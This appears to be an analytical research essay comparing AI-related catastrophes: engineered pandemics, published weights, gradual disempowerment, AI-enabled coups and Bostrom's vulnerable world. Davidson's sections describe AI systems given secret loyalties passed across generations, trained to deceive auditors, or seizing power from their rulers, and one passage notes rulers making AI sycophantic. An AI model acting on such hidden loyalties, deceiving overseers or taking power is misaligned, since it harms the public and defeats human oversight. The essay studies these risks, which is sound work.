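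A severe catastrophe might make further attacks rarer by killing potential attackers and depriving others of laboratories and electricity. Rodriguez doubts that people who could barely feed themselves would manage to use weapons of mass destruction. A commenter replied that survivors might regain those weapons before they regained law and order, treaties or a balance of power. A partial collapse could be more dangerous than a complete one because some groups would never lose the ability to attack. This seems right for moderate pandemics, which would leave nearly all the equipment and expertise in place. But governments could still develop vaccines and tighten controls, so the yearly risk of further attacks could rise or fall.

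A future war may also be worse than her scenarios. Another commenter expected most of the extinction risk from weapons of mass destruction to come from a single conflict fought with much larger arsenals, including millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of bioweapon and billions of drones hunting down survivors.

### Published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can cut off a dangerous user or withdraw the model. Once the company publishes the weights, people can copy the files and remove the safeguards, and nobody can find and delete every copy. Theft has the same result, so keeping weights private reduces the risk of an irreversible release but doesn't eliminate it.

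The cause of a distributed failure can therefore be permanent even when the damage is not. In the calculation, publication affects how often attacks happen but has no direct effect on how long each recovery takes. Suppose publication adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and 1% of such catastrophes are permanent. The extra risk adds about 0.005 percentage points to the chance of permanent loss if it lasts five years, and about 1 percentage point if it lasts a thousand years.

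The danger from a model may fade even though copies of its weights remain. The weights don't improve by themselves, while vaccines, detection and the screening of DNA orders might. But people can retrain an old model or combine it with newer tools, and equipment that is scarce today may become cheap. The lasting effect depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers' other resources, which a government can still influence even if it cannot recall the model.

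### Losing influence without a ruler

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a distributed failure that involves no attack. Companies, governments and ordinary people hand work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, until humans have little influence over any of the systems they live under. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents.

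Voting and consumer choice give people some explicit control over states and economies, but Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human workers, taxpayers and soldiers does more to make these institutions serve people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. If AI did nearly all the work, every government could be in that position.

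Efforts to protect people in one area could weaken them in another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state, but the state would no longer depend on them. Companies made rich by AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion. People might live comfortably but have hardly any say over the future. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford necessities.

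A distributed catastrophe could be very hard to reverse. Past systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, because they still relied on people. An AI-run economy would not rely on people, so strikes and uprisings would achieve as little as they would under an AI-backed dictatorship. There would also be no ruler who might die or change his mind. Rival states can help bring down a dictatorship, but here competition between states would make recovery harder, since a country that kept humans in charge might fall behind one that didn't.

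The main reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is a set of rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper. Its author accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. People would still own the companies and the machines and so receive the income from AI, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing control. If their AI systems were truthful, these leaders would get plenty of warning, and there are few enough of them that they should be able to reach an agreement. The author guesses that total disempowerment with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

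If that is right, many apparent cases of distributed failure would end as concentrated ones, with a small group holding nearly all the power even though nobody had staged a coup. Anyone comparing the two dangers would have to decide which one these cases belong to, to avoid counting them twice.

The author also argues that people could deal with the problem as it emerged, with better evidence and more capable AI, whereas a coup might leave no time to respond. A slow process does give more warning, but those best placed to act early might be benefiting from the change, and by the time everyone wanted to stop it, they might no longer be able to. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people and firms who resist handing decisions to AI will lose out to those who don't, which would leave fewer influential people willing to object. The chance of recovery would then be high at first and fall over time.

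Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the theory includes the feedback that speeds the process up but omits the feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so the process could branch or reverse. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and they argue that pressure from the economy, culture and the state would make coordination harder. Neither argument shows how much people would resist, or whether they would do so early enough.

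How much a permanent loss of control matters also depends on whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. The reply's author thinks well-aligned AI could govern better than selfish and incompetent humans, and that refusing its help might be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues count losing control as an enormous loss of human potential even if people prosper. Someone who disagrees could accept that the change is permanent and still think each year of it brings little or no loss.

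### A range for the non-recovery share

For deliberate misuse, the best starting point is still the pandemic forecasts, which implied that between about 0.04% and 4% of human-caused epidemics killing more than 100,000 people would end in extinction. Survivors might also never rebuild. If, as a guess, permanent collapse follows 1% to 10% of the engineered pandemics that kill at least a tenth of humanity without causing extinction, then humanity would fail to recover from about 0.08% to 0.4% of these epidemics on the superforecasters' numbers and 4% to 5% on the biorisk experts'.

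A defensible range is therefore about 0.1% to 5%. For pandemics that kill at least a tenth of humanity, the same method gives roughly 2% to 40%. Rodriguez's analysis supports the lower part of both ranges, because the higher figures require a disease that kills almost everyone directly, rather than one that causes a collapse that kills the survivors. In the earlier invented example, the catastrophe tied with the durable dictatorship at a share of 2%, which is within the first range.

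Gradual disempowerment doesn't belong in this range, because averaging it with pandemics would give a number that was accurate for neither. If it became complete, it might be permanent in most cases, but there is no good estimate of how likely that is.

The range for misuse could also easily be wrong, because very few people have studied recovery. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else. Yet she reports spending 5 to 10 hours on how survivors would get food, water and power in the mildest case, one to two hours on whether they would kill each other, and about an hour on whether natural disasters would kill the last 800,000. MacAskill advised her project, so his agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

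## Davidson's comparison of AI-enabled coups with AI-assisted terrorism

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, thinks AI-enabled coups are a more important danger than AI-assisted terrorism. He defines an AI-enabled coup as one person or a small group using advanced AI to take illegitimate control of a state. He puts the chance of one in the United States at roughly 10% over 30 years, but this is a spoken guess and covers only that country. He made the comparison with terrorism in an interview, after warning that he had not thought about it in depth. His reasons depart from the common view that concentrated failures are less likely than distributed ones.

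### How AI could make a coup easier

People who want to seize a state need help from soldiers and officials, many of whom would refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. They assume AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

In the simplest case, an AI workforce is openly loyal to one leader. A president could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do, but soldiers can refuse an illegal order and these robots would not. In the August 2025 AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that this would go against the intention of the US Constitution, but that he could not be confident its text ruled it out.

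AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could order its systems to build a next generation that served him while appearing to serve the public. Each generation could pass the loyalty on, until it reached the systems that control weapons. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stood aside, and Davidson thinks 10% of an automated force could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing.

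Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to develop new weapons, hack existing ones or outmanoeuvre their political opponents. It would also help them make other AI systems loyal to them, openly or in secret.

The report gives no probability for any of this, and it notes in a footnote that it makes no claim about how many people would try to seize power. Any estimate of the risk has to include an estimate of that number.

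### The 10% estimate

In a July 2025 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, Davidson guessed that the chance of a coup in the United States over the next 30 years was "10% or something". Ignoring AI and considering only existing political trends, he would have said around 2%. He attributed the difference to fast progress in AI, a lack of interest in regulating AI companies, and weak constraints on the president. The Cognitive Revolution reposted the interview with a transcript as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

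Davidson gave 10% again on AXRP, this time without a time limit, and called the number "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some extra influence. He was less sure that anyone would do something as extreme as building a secret loyalty into the AI, or that the plan would work. He suggested 40% for each of these two steps, which gives 16% for both. If the earlier conditions have a combined chance of 60%, the result is about 10%. This covers only the company route, and he remarked that perhaps he should add the presidential route to it. Two independent routes at 10% each would give 19%.

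Spread evenly over 30 years, a 10% risk is about 0.35% a year, compared with 0.07% for the estimate without AI. But Davidson expects the danger to appear and be settled within about four years, possibly without an election in between, so the risk wouldn't be the same each year. If the country gets through that period, he thinks it could program the AI systems that run its government and army to protect the balance of power, so that no coup could succeed unless most people wanted it. The total risk over a century might then stay close to 10%, whereas extending the yearly rate would give about 30%.

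When the host asked about the next five years, Davidson said there was some risk but gave no figure. He saw a risk only because AI might soon automate AI research. In that case, a few people could control superintelligent systems within four years, and a coup could follow a year later.

The rise from 2% to 10% also understates how much AI could increase the expected harm from coups. A coup without AI would presumably produce an ordinary autocracy, which have lasted about fourteen years on average. A 2% chance of fourteen years is an expected 0.28 years of dictatorship. If AI allowed the regime to last a thousand years on average, a 10% chance would be an expected 100 years, about 350 times as much. The higher probability would account for only a factor of five of that increase, and the rest would come from the assumed duration, which isn't part of Davidson's 10% estimate.

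### From one country to the world

A coup in Washington would be a disaster for Americans, but it would not by itself give anyone permanent control of the world. That would take at least four further steps:

- The AI systems that carried out the coup stay loyal to its leader.
- The United States has, or soon gains, a decisive lead over every other power.
- The leader uses that lead to take control of the rest of the world.
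- The resulting regime lasts indefinitely.

The leader might be wrong to think his AI is loyal. Davidson and colleagues point out that misaligned systems could help him take power and then seize it for themselves. They also suggest several ways a country that led in AI might come to dominate the others. It could stop them from developing powerful AI, invent weapons that upset the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did, sustain faster economic growth, or take control of solar energy in space.

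None of the three authors gives probabilities for these steps. The figures below are invented, and each is the probability of a step if the earlier steps have happened.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all four | Permanent world control, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

The highest result is about a hundred times the lowest, so accepting Davidson's 10% still leaves the chance of permanent world control very uncertain. The result in the middle row is about twice Clare's estimate of 0.3% for stable totalitarianism.

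There is a case for the upper rows. An AI-enabled coup requires very capable AI, so if one has happened, the leading country is more likely than average to be far ahead. A person who has overthrown his own government is also more likely than most leaders to try to dominate other countries. Davidson thinks the United States would be unlikely to dominate the world as long as power inside it stayed divided. Some American factions value trade and foreign allies, and competition between American companies would hold down the price other countries paid for AI, but a dictator could remove both restraints.

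But the easiest kind of coup may be the one that gives its leader the smallest advantage abroad. Davidson thinks a president with a loyal robot army wouldn't need brilliant strategic advice, because the plan is obvious. He also says that drones and surveillance could help a president who already had some political support, even without the most advanced AI. Such a regime would control the United States without a decisive lead over China. If coups like that make up much of the 10%, the probability at the second step, that the leader goes on to rule the world, should be well below 50%.

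Clare's case of a single lost country also matters here. In the middle row, the AI stays loyal in half of all coups, and the leader fails to gain world control in three-quarters of those. If 30% of these national regimes lasted indefinitely, their probability would be 10% × 50% × 75% × 30%, or about 1.1%. That is nearly twice the figure for permanent world control, although such a ruler would control only part of humanity's future. The 30% is high if foreign powers intervene, as Davidson and colleagues think they could, but less so if they sign a permanent treaty of the kind MacAskill describes.

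The 10% also leaves out every other country. On AXRP, Davidson said that autocracies such as China and Russia were at very high risk because their rulers have already taken many of the steps an American president would have to take. The chance of an AI-enabled seizure or entrenchment of power somewhere must therefore be higher than 10%. He added that a coup in a weak country would matter much less to someone who cares only about the very long term, since its ruler would probably control little of the future. Counting weak countries therefore lowers the average loss per coup.

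### Why he ranks coups above bioterrorism

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked how AI-enabled coups ranked among the dangers of advanced AI. Davidson ranked them second, behind takeover by AI itself and ahead of AI-assisted biological attacks by terrorists and misuse of AI for hacking. Given how few people work on each problem, he thought extra effort on coups was worth even more than extra effort on AI takeover. When Filan asked whether coups were worse than AI-enabled terrorism or more likely, Davidson's answer combined the two.

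| Reason | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Someone who seizes power with AI could hang on to it for a very long time | Permanence |
| A bioweapon is unlikely to kill everyone, especially if AI improves defences | Permanence |
| Many people want power, but very few want everybody dead | Probability |
| AI development already tends to put control in a few hands | Probability |
| Developers test for biological dangers and could restrict a model that posed them | Probability |
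| Defences against pathogens are in everyone's interest, including the powerful | Both |

The last reason concerns both because some defences, such as screening orders for DNA, prevent attacks, while others, such as vaccines, limit the damage.

Davidson seems to think a coup is both more likely and more permanent, which would mean there is no trade-off between probability and permanence. But his remarks about probability are mostly about an attack meant to kill everyone. Forecasts of the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people range from about 6% to 36% when extended over 30 years, so his 10% for a coup is towards the lower end. Coups look more likely than bioterrorism only if we ignore the much larger number of attacks that wouldn't kill everyone.

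The argument from motives is also weaker than it sounds. The expected number of attempts depends on how many people have the means as well as on how rare the motive is, and far more people might be able to make a pathogen than to stage a coup. For example, if 50 people could seize power and 2% of them would try, we should expect one attempt. In Righetti's AI scenario, about 981,000 people could make a known virus, so we should again expect about one attempt even if only one in a million of them tried.

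Davidson replies that society can limit how many people have the means to commit mass murder with AI. Somebody would have to release a dangerous model widely enough for the few people who wanted to use it that way to get it, even though tests had shown what it could do. He says it may or may not eventually become necessary to stop companies from publishing the most capable models, depending on how far published models lag behind closed ones and how quickly defences improve.

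This is a good argument, but its estimate of the danger from terrorism depends on restricting powerful AI to a few companies, which could increase the danger of a coup by creating more of the exclusive access that Davidson fears. A fair comparison has to assume the same policy for both dangers.

Under Davidson's own proposals, the conflict could be milder than that. He would prefer several closely regulated companies to a single national project. Two companies with separately trained systems could check each other's AI for secret loyalties, and an army could let one company's system control a robot and give the other's the power to shut it down. Neither company would have to publish its model, so this arrangement would limit access to dangerous biological knowledge without trusting everything to one group. It wouldn't help if the companies' leaders conspired.

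The point about shared interests is stronger. Almost everybody would also lose from a coup, and in the Cognitive Revolution transcript Davidson argues that powerful people could therefore keep each other in check. But the person best placed to prevent a coup may be the one who would gain from it, whereas hardly any president or company director would benefit from a deadly epidemic. This makes cooperation against pathogens easier, but it doesn't ensure that anyone pays for the defences in time, since each country would rather others paid.

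Davidson's ranking on permanence holds up for some estimates of extinction risk but not for others. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 0.01%. If a coup has a 10% chance of happening, one coup in a thousand would have to become permanent to match that risk. The biorisk experts' estimate was 1%, so one coup in ten would have to become permanent. In the middle row of the table above, about one in sixteen leads to permanent world control, which puts coups well ahead on the superforecasters' estimate but not on the experts'. Purely national regimes could make up the difference if people counted losing one country as a large part of losing everything.

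### Whether a coup could prevent something worse

The comparison with AI takeover led to the more heated question of whether preventing coups might do harm. In *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post announcing the report, Davidson wrote that the problem was neglected enough to justify work on it even if human takeover was only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. By human takeover he means one person or a small group using AI to take over the world.

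Davidson made this concession for the sake of argument. Earlier, in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) had leaned towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. He argued that companies train AI systems to be kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded human selfishness, and that the people most willing to seize power may be unusually cruel or vengeful. A superintelligent AI would also be less likely to make catastrophic mistakes, though a human ruler who took its advice could avoid them too.

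The note, which he describes as rough, also gives reasons against this view. An AI takeover would be evidence that training had failed, and nobody knows what such a system would value. Companies may also train AI mostly on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. Davidson expects large differences among human rulers too, so a single ratio between human and AI takeover hides a lot of variation. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that rule by ten people would be better than rule by one, because a group would represent more moral views and leave more room for compromise.

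A commenter on the forum post used the one-tenth figure against the argument, reasoning that a human takeover might end the competition between AI developers that makes AI takeover likely. If a human takeover reduces the future's value by only a tenth, while AI takeover eliminates nearly all of it, the human takeover is preferable whenever the chance of AI takeover would otherwise exceed 10%. The commenter thought most people who had studied the subject would put the chance above 10%. Davidson later gave his own rough estimate of AI takeover on AXRP, also 10%, which would leave him almost exactly at the break-even point.

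The threshold rises if the new ruler's AI might still take power from him. With a 5% chance of that, the expected loss after a human takeover is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1, or 14.5% of the future's value. The coup would then be an improvement only if the chance of AI takeover without it exceeded 14.5%.

Finnveden agreed with the commenter that the remaining risk of AI takeover should be much lower after a successful coup. A coup would end the race within the country. It would also be reassuring about alignment, since the AI could have kept power but handed it to a human. But he rejected the assumption that a coup would be as likely to replace a future in which AI took over as one in which nobody did.

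Most people would oppose the coup, so its leader would have few people to supervise his AI, and a misaligned system would have an easy opportunity to take power for itself. Coups that succeed for their human leaders would therefore happen mainly where alignment had gone well and AI takeover was already unlikely. Without these coups, nobody would have taken over in most cases.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose alignment works in 80% of possible futures and fails in the other 20%, and that the chance of AI takeover without a coup is 2% if it works and 60% if it fails. The overall chance is 13.6%, so the commenter's rule favours a coup. But if somebody attempts one, the AI hands over power if it is aligned and keeps it if it isn't. If the leader's rule loses 10% of the future's value and AI takeover loses all of it, the expected loss from the attempt is 0.8 ×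 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 28%, about twice the 13.6% without it. Even a coup that puts its leader in charge loses 10% of the future's value in a world where the expected loss would otherwise have been 2%.

Another participant doubted that a successful coup would lower the remaining risk by much, because countries might keep racing each other and a misaligned AI might keep a human ruler in place for as long as he was useful. Finnveden answered that a country capable of producing such a coup might be far enough ahead to end the international race too, but he accepted that this would not work if the race was close. He was also unsure what to call a regime whose ruler believed he was in charge but whose AI was certain to displace him eventually. The reassuring evidence about alignment is weaker if nobody can distinguish that regime from a real human takeover.

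Davidson acknowledged that his remark had assumed work against coups would leave the risk of AI takeover unchanged. He thought such work would usually reduce both risks. If one person could hope to dominate the world, everyone would have more reason to race, and a misaligned AI could offer ambitious people help in return for influence. Someone planning a coup might also train AI to deceive auditors, rush it into military use, or carry out AI-written plans without fully understanding them.

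For that reason, he preferred to judge measures one at a time. Besides the audits that Hadshar mentions, he thought protection against tampering and openness about what AI systems can do would make both kinds of takeover harder. As an exception, he named putting all advanced AI development into one project, which he guessed would make human takeover more likely but misaligned AI less likely. Finnveden agreed that the details mattered, and said that anyone who believed the one-tenth figure should be careful about measures that prevented coups but raised the risk of AI takeover.

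These replies are a better answer to the commenter than disputing the one-tenth ratio, because they apply even if human takeover really is much less bad. They are less effective if the objection is instead that the coup would prevent engineered pandemics, since a ruler's AI might stay loyal and still be very good at catching people who make pathogens. But that version is much weaker to begin with, because the estimated probabilities of extinction are so low. If we count only extinction and assume the ruler would remove the danger completely, the biorisk experts' 1% estimate implies that a coup would be worth having only if it were less than a hundredth as bad as extinction. On the superforecasters' estimate, it would have to be less than one ten-thousandth as bad.

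## Bostrom and Herd on accepting central control to prevent scattered destruction

Accepting a dictator to prevent engineered pandemics is hard to justify while the chance of extinction is 1% or less. It would be easier to justify if somebody discovered a simple way to destroy cities or kill billions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019), Nick Bostrom asks what the world would have to accept if such a discovery is coming. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Seth Herd goes further and argues that one person's secure control over superintelligent AI would probably turn out well.

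### An urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than caution.

Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a bomb needed only a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. In that case, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other scientists would have found it too, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Even in the version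 that Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities and the survivors live under strict surveillance.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

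- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes;
- no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake;
- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 in a world of eight billion. Punishment would not deter them, and making humanity kinder would hardly help. He suggests that halving the residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require to cause disaster. If the number could be anywhere from one to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the residual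 would prevent disaster in only about 6% of cases.

The hypothesis also covers dangers other than terrorism. A new weapon might give a few powerful states a strong reason to strike first, or millions of people might each profit from slightly harmful actions that together cause a catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, has much the same structure as the second case.

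Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in a post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the related claim that mass destruction is getting easier. He has yet to see a data series showing this trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else, and he warns against designing policy around extreme and very unlikely cases. The laboratory trial with novices, in which AI made no clear difference, supports his doubts, but only for models from mid-2025.

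However, a lack of trend is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they understand enough chemistry to produce some oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could set the whole surface alight, and they would have found no sign of the danger in data from earlier centuries.

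### Policing everyone and governing every state

Stopping all technological progress would prevent black balls, but Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He sees more promise in slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, though this would still leave the world exposed to any weapon without a workable defence. He thinks a general solution requires extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance.

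Bostrom illustrates what the policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. At $140 per person, watching eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. World governance would also be necessary, because a single country that refused to monitor its citizens could shelter an attacker whose pathogen kills billions elsewhere, and because domestic surveillance does nothing to stop a government that wants to strike first.

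Bostrom acknowledges that these remedies could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, he says, "it could be game over for political progress". Caplan warns similarly about a single government. AI that could enforce a regime's goals indefinitely would make such a capture harder to undo.

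### A recoverable disaster and a remedy that may be permanent

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it does at least as much harm as "the death of 15 per cent of the world population" or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He considers limiting the term to existential catastrophes but chooses a lower threshold, because he thinks people who distrust surveillance would still accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

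Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. That share is more than twice the combined share of humanity killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. The world would almost certainly recover from such a disaster, since Rodriguez thinks extinction exceedingly unlikely even if half of humanity died. The threshold is a minimum, so it also covers far worse events, but someone could accept the hypothesis as written without believing that anything permanent is likely.

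This creates a mismatch, because the remedy risks creating a regime that never ends. How much of that risk is worth accepting depends on what would happen without the remedy. The table uses the earlier invented figures of 50 years for a recovery and an average of 10,000 years for a permanent state. It assumes that devastation is certain without the remedy, that the remedy prevents it completely, and that a year of tyranny is as bad as a year of the aftermath.

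| What happens without the remedy | Expected years of loss | Added risk of permanent tyranny worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| One disaster, and recovery is certain | 50 | 0.5% |
| One disaster, with a 2% chance of no recovery | 249 | 2.5% |
| One disaster, with a 20% chance of no recovery | 2,040 | 20% |
| Another disaster about a century after each recovery | 3,300 | 33% |

At Bostrom's minimum threshold, a world surveillance state would not be worth creating if it added even one percentage point to the chance of permanent tyranny. The third row is loosely based on his remark about technologies that let an average person kill at least a million people. He thinks such a technology may be roughly equally likely to be capable of killing one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, which gives a one-in-five chance that it could kill everyone.

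The last row may be closest to what worries him. The world stays vulnerable as long as the dangerous knowledge survives and no defence exists, so survivors would face the same danger each time they rebuilt. Civilisation could then recover from every disaster but never progress far before the next one.

All these percentages should be multiplied by the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bostrom says more generally that the strength of the reason for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to that probability. If that probability is 50%, the highest acceptable risk in the table falls from 33% to about 17%.

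He doesn't attempt a calculation like this or judge whether the remedies would be good overall. He says almost nothing about their drawbacks because he considers them already well known, and he warns that his silence doesn't mean the objections are weak. The paper therefore gives one important reason for central control, which has to be weighed against the objections it leaves out.

### Building the system before the danger appears

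Bostrom objects to the compromise of waiting for clear evidence of a black ball before building a surveillance system, because the warning might come only hours or days before the first attack, and a reliable system would take years to build. He suggests that states could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he accepts that this means "turnkey totalitarianism", since anyone who gained control of the system could turn it on. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use would lower the risk, though he is unsure how well that would work in practice.

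He also points out that building early could make tyranny less likely by preventing a more dangerous system that a frightened government would build during a crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that the careful, early version carries a 2% risk of tyranny and the crisis version 20%. Building early is then safer only if the crisis version would otherwise have more than a 10% chance of being built. The chance could realistically be that high, but anyone who wants to build the system has a motive to overestimate it.

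Another approach is to map possible technologies and identify the dangerous ones in advance, as Milan Ćirković proposes in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom in the same journal. A good map would let governments prepare for particular threats instead of watching everyone all the time. The record of such predictions isn't encouraging. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, was certain that the atomic bomb would never go off.

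Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures. For example, a small number of closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA so that laboratories didn't need their own machines, and staff in certain laboratories could undergo background checks. These measures would cover only some dangers, but they wouldn't give anyone the means to rule the world.

### Herd's case for a single ruler

Herd considers a world in which artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, obeys one person. If that person can keep power for as long as they want, he puts the chance of good to very good results at 90–99%. "Good" here means a future that both the people living in it and thoughtful people today would approve of. He puts the chance of a truly horrible result at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control.

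Herd is optimistic about the ruler because he thinks competition for power makes people worse and secure power makes most of them better. Past rulers risked death or torture if they lost power, and their advisers were afraid to tell them the truth. Herd attributes more deaths under dictators to incompetence than to malice. In the Soviet region of Ryazan, for example, a party chief promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe and well informed, and he could be generous while giving up almost nothing. Herd also expects criticism and honest advice to improve the ruler's values over decades or centuries.

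The evidence for this is thin. Herd says that the psychological literature supports him only indirectly and that nobody has ever held power of this kind. His main historical example, the treatment of serfs in imperial Russia, comes entirely from two AI models' answers to his questions. He acknowledges all this and calls his uncertainty large, which makes the top of his range, 99%, hard to defend.

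Herd also argues that distributing control of AI is worse. If many people control AI that can invent weapons and build better AI, somebody vicious enough will eventually attack with it, and whoever strikes first may win everything. Defenders would need an answer to every kind of attack. They could instead try to monitor all the world's computing and manufacturing, but whoever ran the monitoring would have the central power that distributing control was supposed to prevent.

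He limits this argument to AI that could take over the world, create superweapons or rapidly build other AI that could do so. It doesn't apply to models that help with cyberattacks or even engineered bioweapons, and he thinks today's openly available models probably make the world safer. The epidemics that Righetti and others forecast are therefore mostly outside his argument. In a footnote he adds that he would be undecided between concentrating and spreading power if it weren't for the risk of misaligned AI escaping control, which grows with each additional developer. So his essay doesn't show that deliberate misuse is worse than dictatorship. He would also prefer to slow or pause AI development.

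### When permanence protects a good outcome

In the earlier formula, each year under an unchecked ruler counts as a loss. If Herd is right, most of those years would be a gain, and a regime that never ended would be better than one that soon fell.

If every outcome is permanent, duration drops out of the comparison and only probability and quality matter. Let a lasting good future be worth 1 and permanent ruin 0. Let a horrible ruler be worth −k, so that k says how many times worse than nothing his rule is, measured against how good the good future is. If p is the chance of a horrible ruler and x is the chance that spreading AI leads to ruin, one ruler is the better choice when

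**x > p × (1 + k)**

The table shows how high the chance of ruin would have to be.

| Chance of a horrible ruler | As bad as the good future is good (k = 1) | Ten times as bad (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 11% |
| 5% | 10% | 55% |
| 10% | 20% | 110%, so never |

Herd's range therefore supports almost any conclusion, depending on how bad the worst rulers would be. Someone who expects them to cause enormous suffering could accept his probabilities and still reject a single ruler under all circumstances. Herd thinks a small, cooperative group would be safer than one person, because averaging its members' wishes would remove most of the danger from a single sadist.

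### Would an unconstrained ruler change course?

Herd published a summary of his essay alongside an opposing one by a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it, after the two spent about a month revising their drafts in response to each other. cousin_it argues that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them, and gives Leopold II of Belgium as an example. Leopold was good to the Belgians, who had some power over him, and monstrous to the Congolese, who had none.

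Herd attributes Leopold's cruelty to the profits from rubber, a motive that would disappear if AI could produce everything. cousin_it replies that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, but that did not save them. However, the settlers wanted their land, so greed and unequal power were both present again. History can't easily separate these two causes, so how a ruler with no material needs would behave remains an open question. cousin_it's better point is that such a ruler, even without greed, could still force his religion on everyone or replace people with creatures he liked more.

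A commenter on Herd's essay objected that the essay excuses people who were willing to torture for a modest profit. Herd answered that most powerful people still have more empathy than sadism, and that this is enough when kindness requires no sacrifice. That may be true of food and housing, but some desires conflict with other people's welfare however rich everyone is. One is the wish for adulation, which Herd himself lists as a risk.

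The two writers also disagree about whether rulers would want honest advice from an AI. cousin_it expects rulers to demand an AI that agrees with them, as they have always preferred flatterers. In the main text, Herd says a ruler would have to ask for flattery explicitly, would remember having asked, and would probably see it as weakness. But in a later footnote he says that people's tendency to avoid those who raise painful questions will also lead them to tell their AI to be sycophantic. If the footnote is right, a ruler who needs moral improvement could switch off its main source in Herd's account.

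The dispute depends on whether a bad ruler is more likely to reform than a good one is to turn bad. Suppose a bad ruler has a 1% chance each year of reforming, and a good one has a 0.1% chance of turning bad. In the long run, a ruler would be good about 91% of the time, whatever he was like at the start. If the two rates were swapped, he would be good only about 9% of the time. Herd could therefore be right that a ruler's initial character matters less than how power changes him, but wrong about whether it changes him for better or worse.

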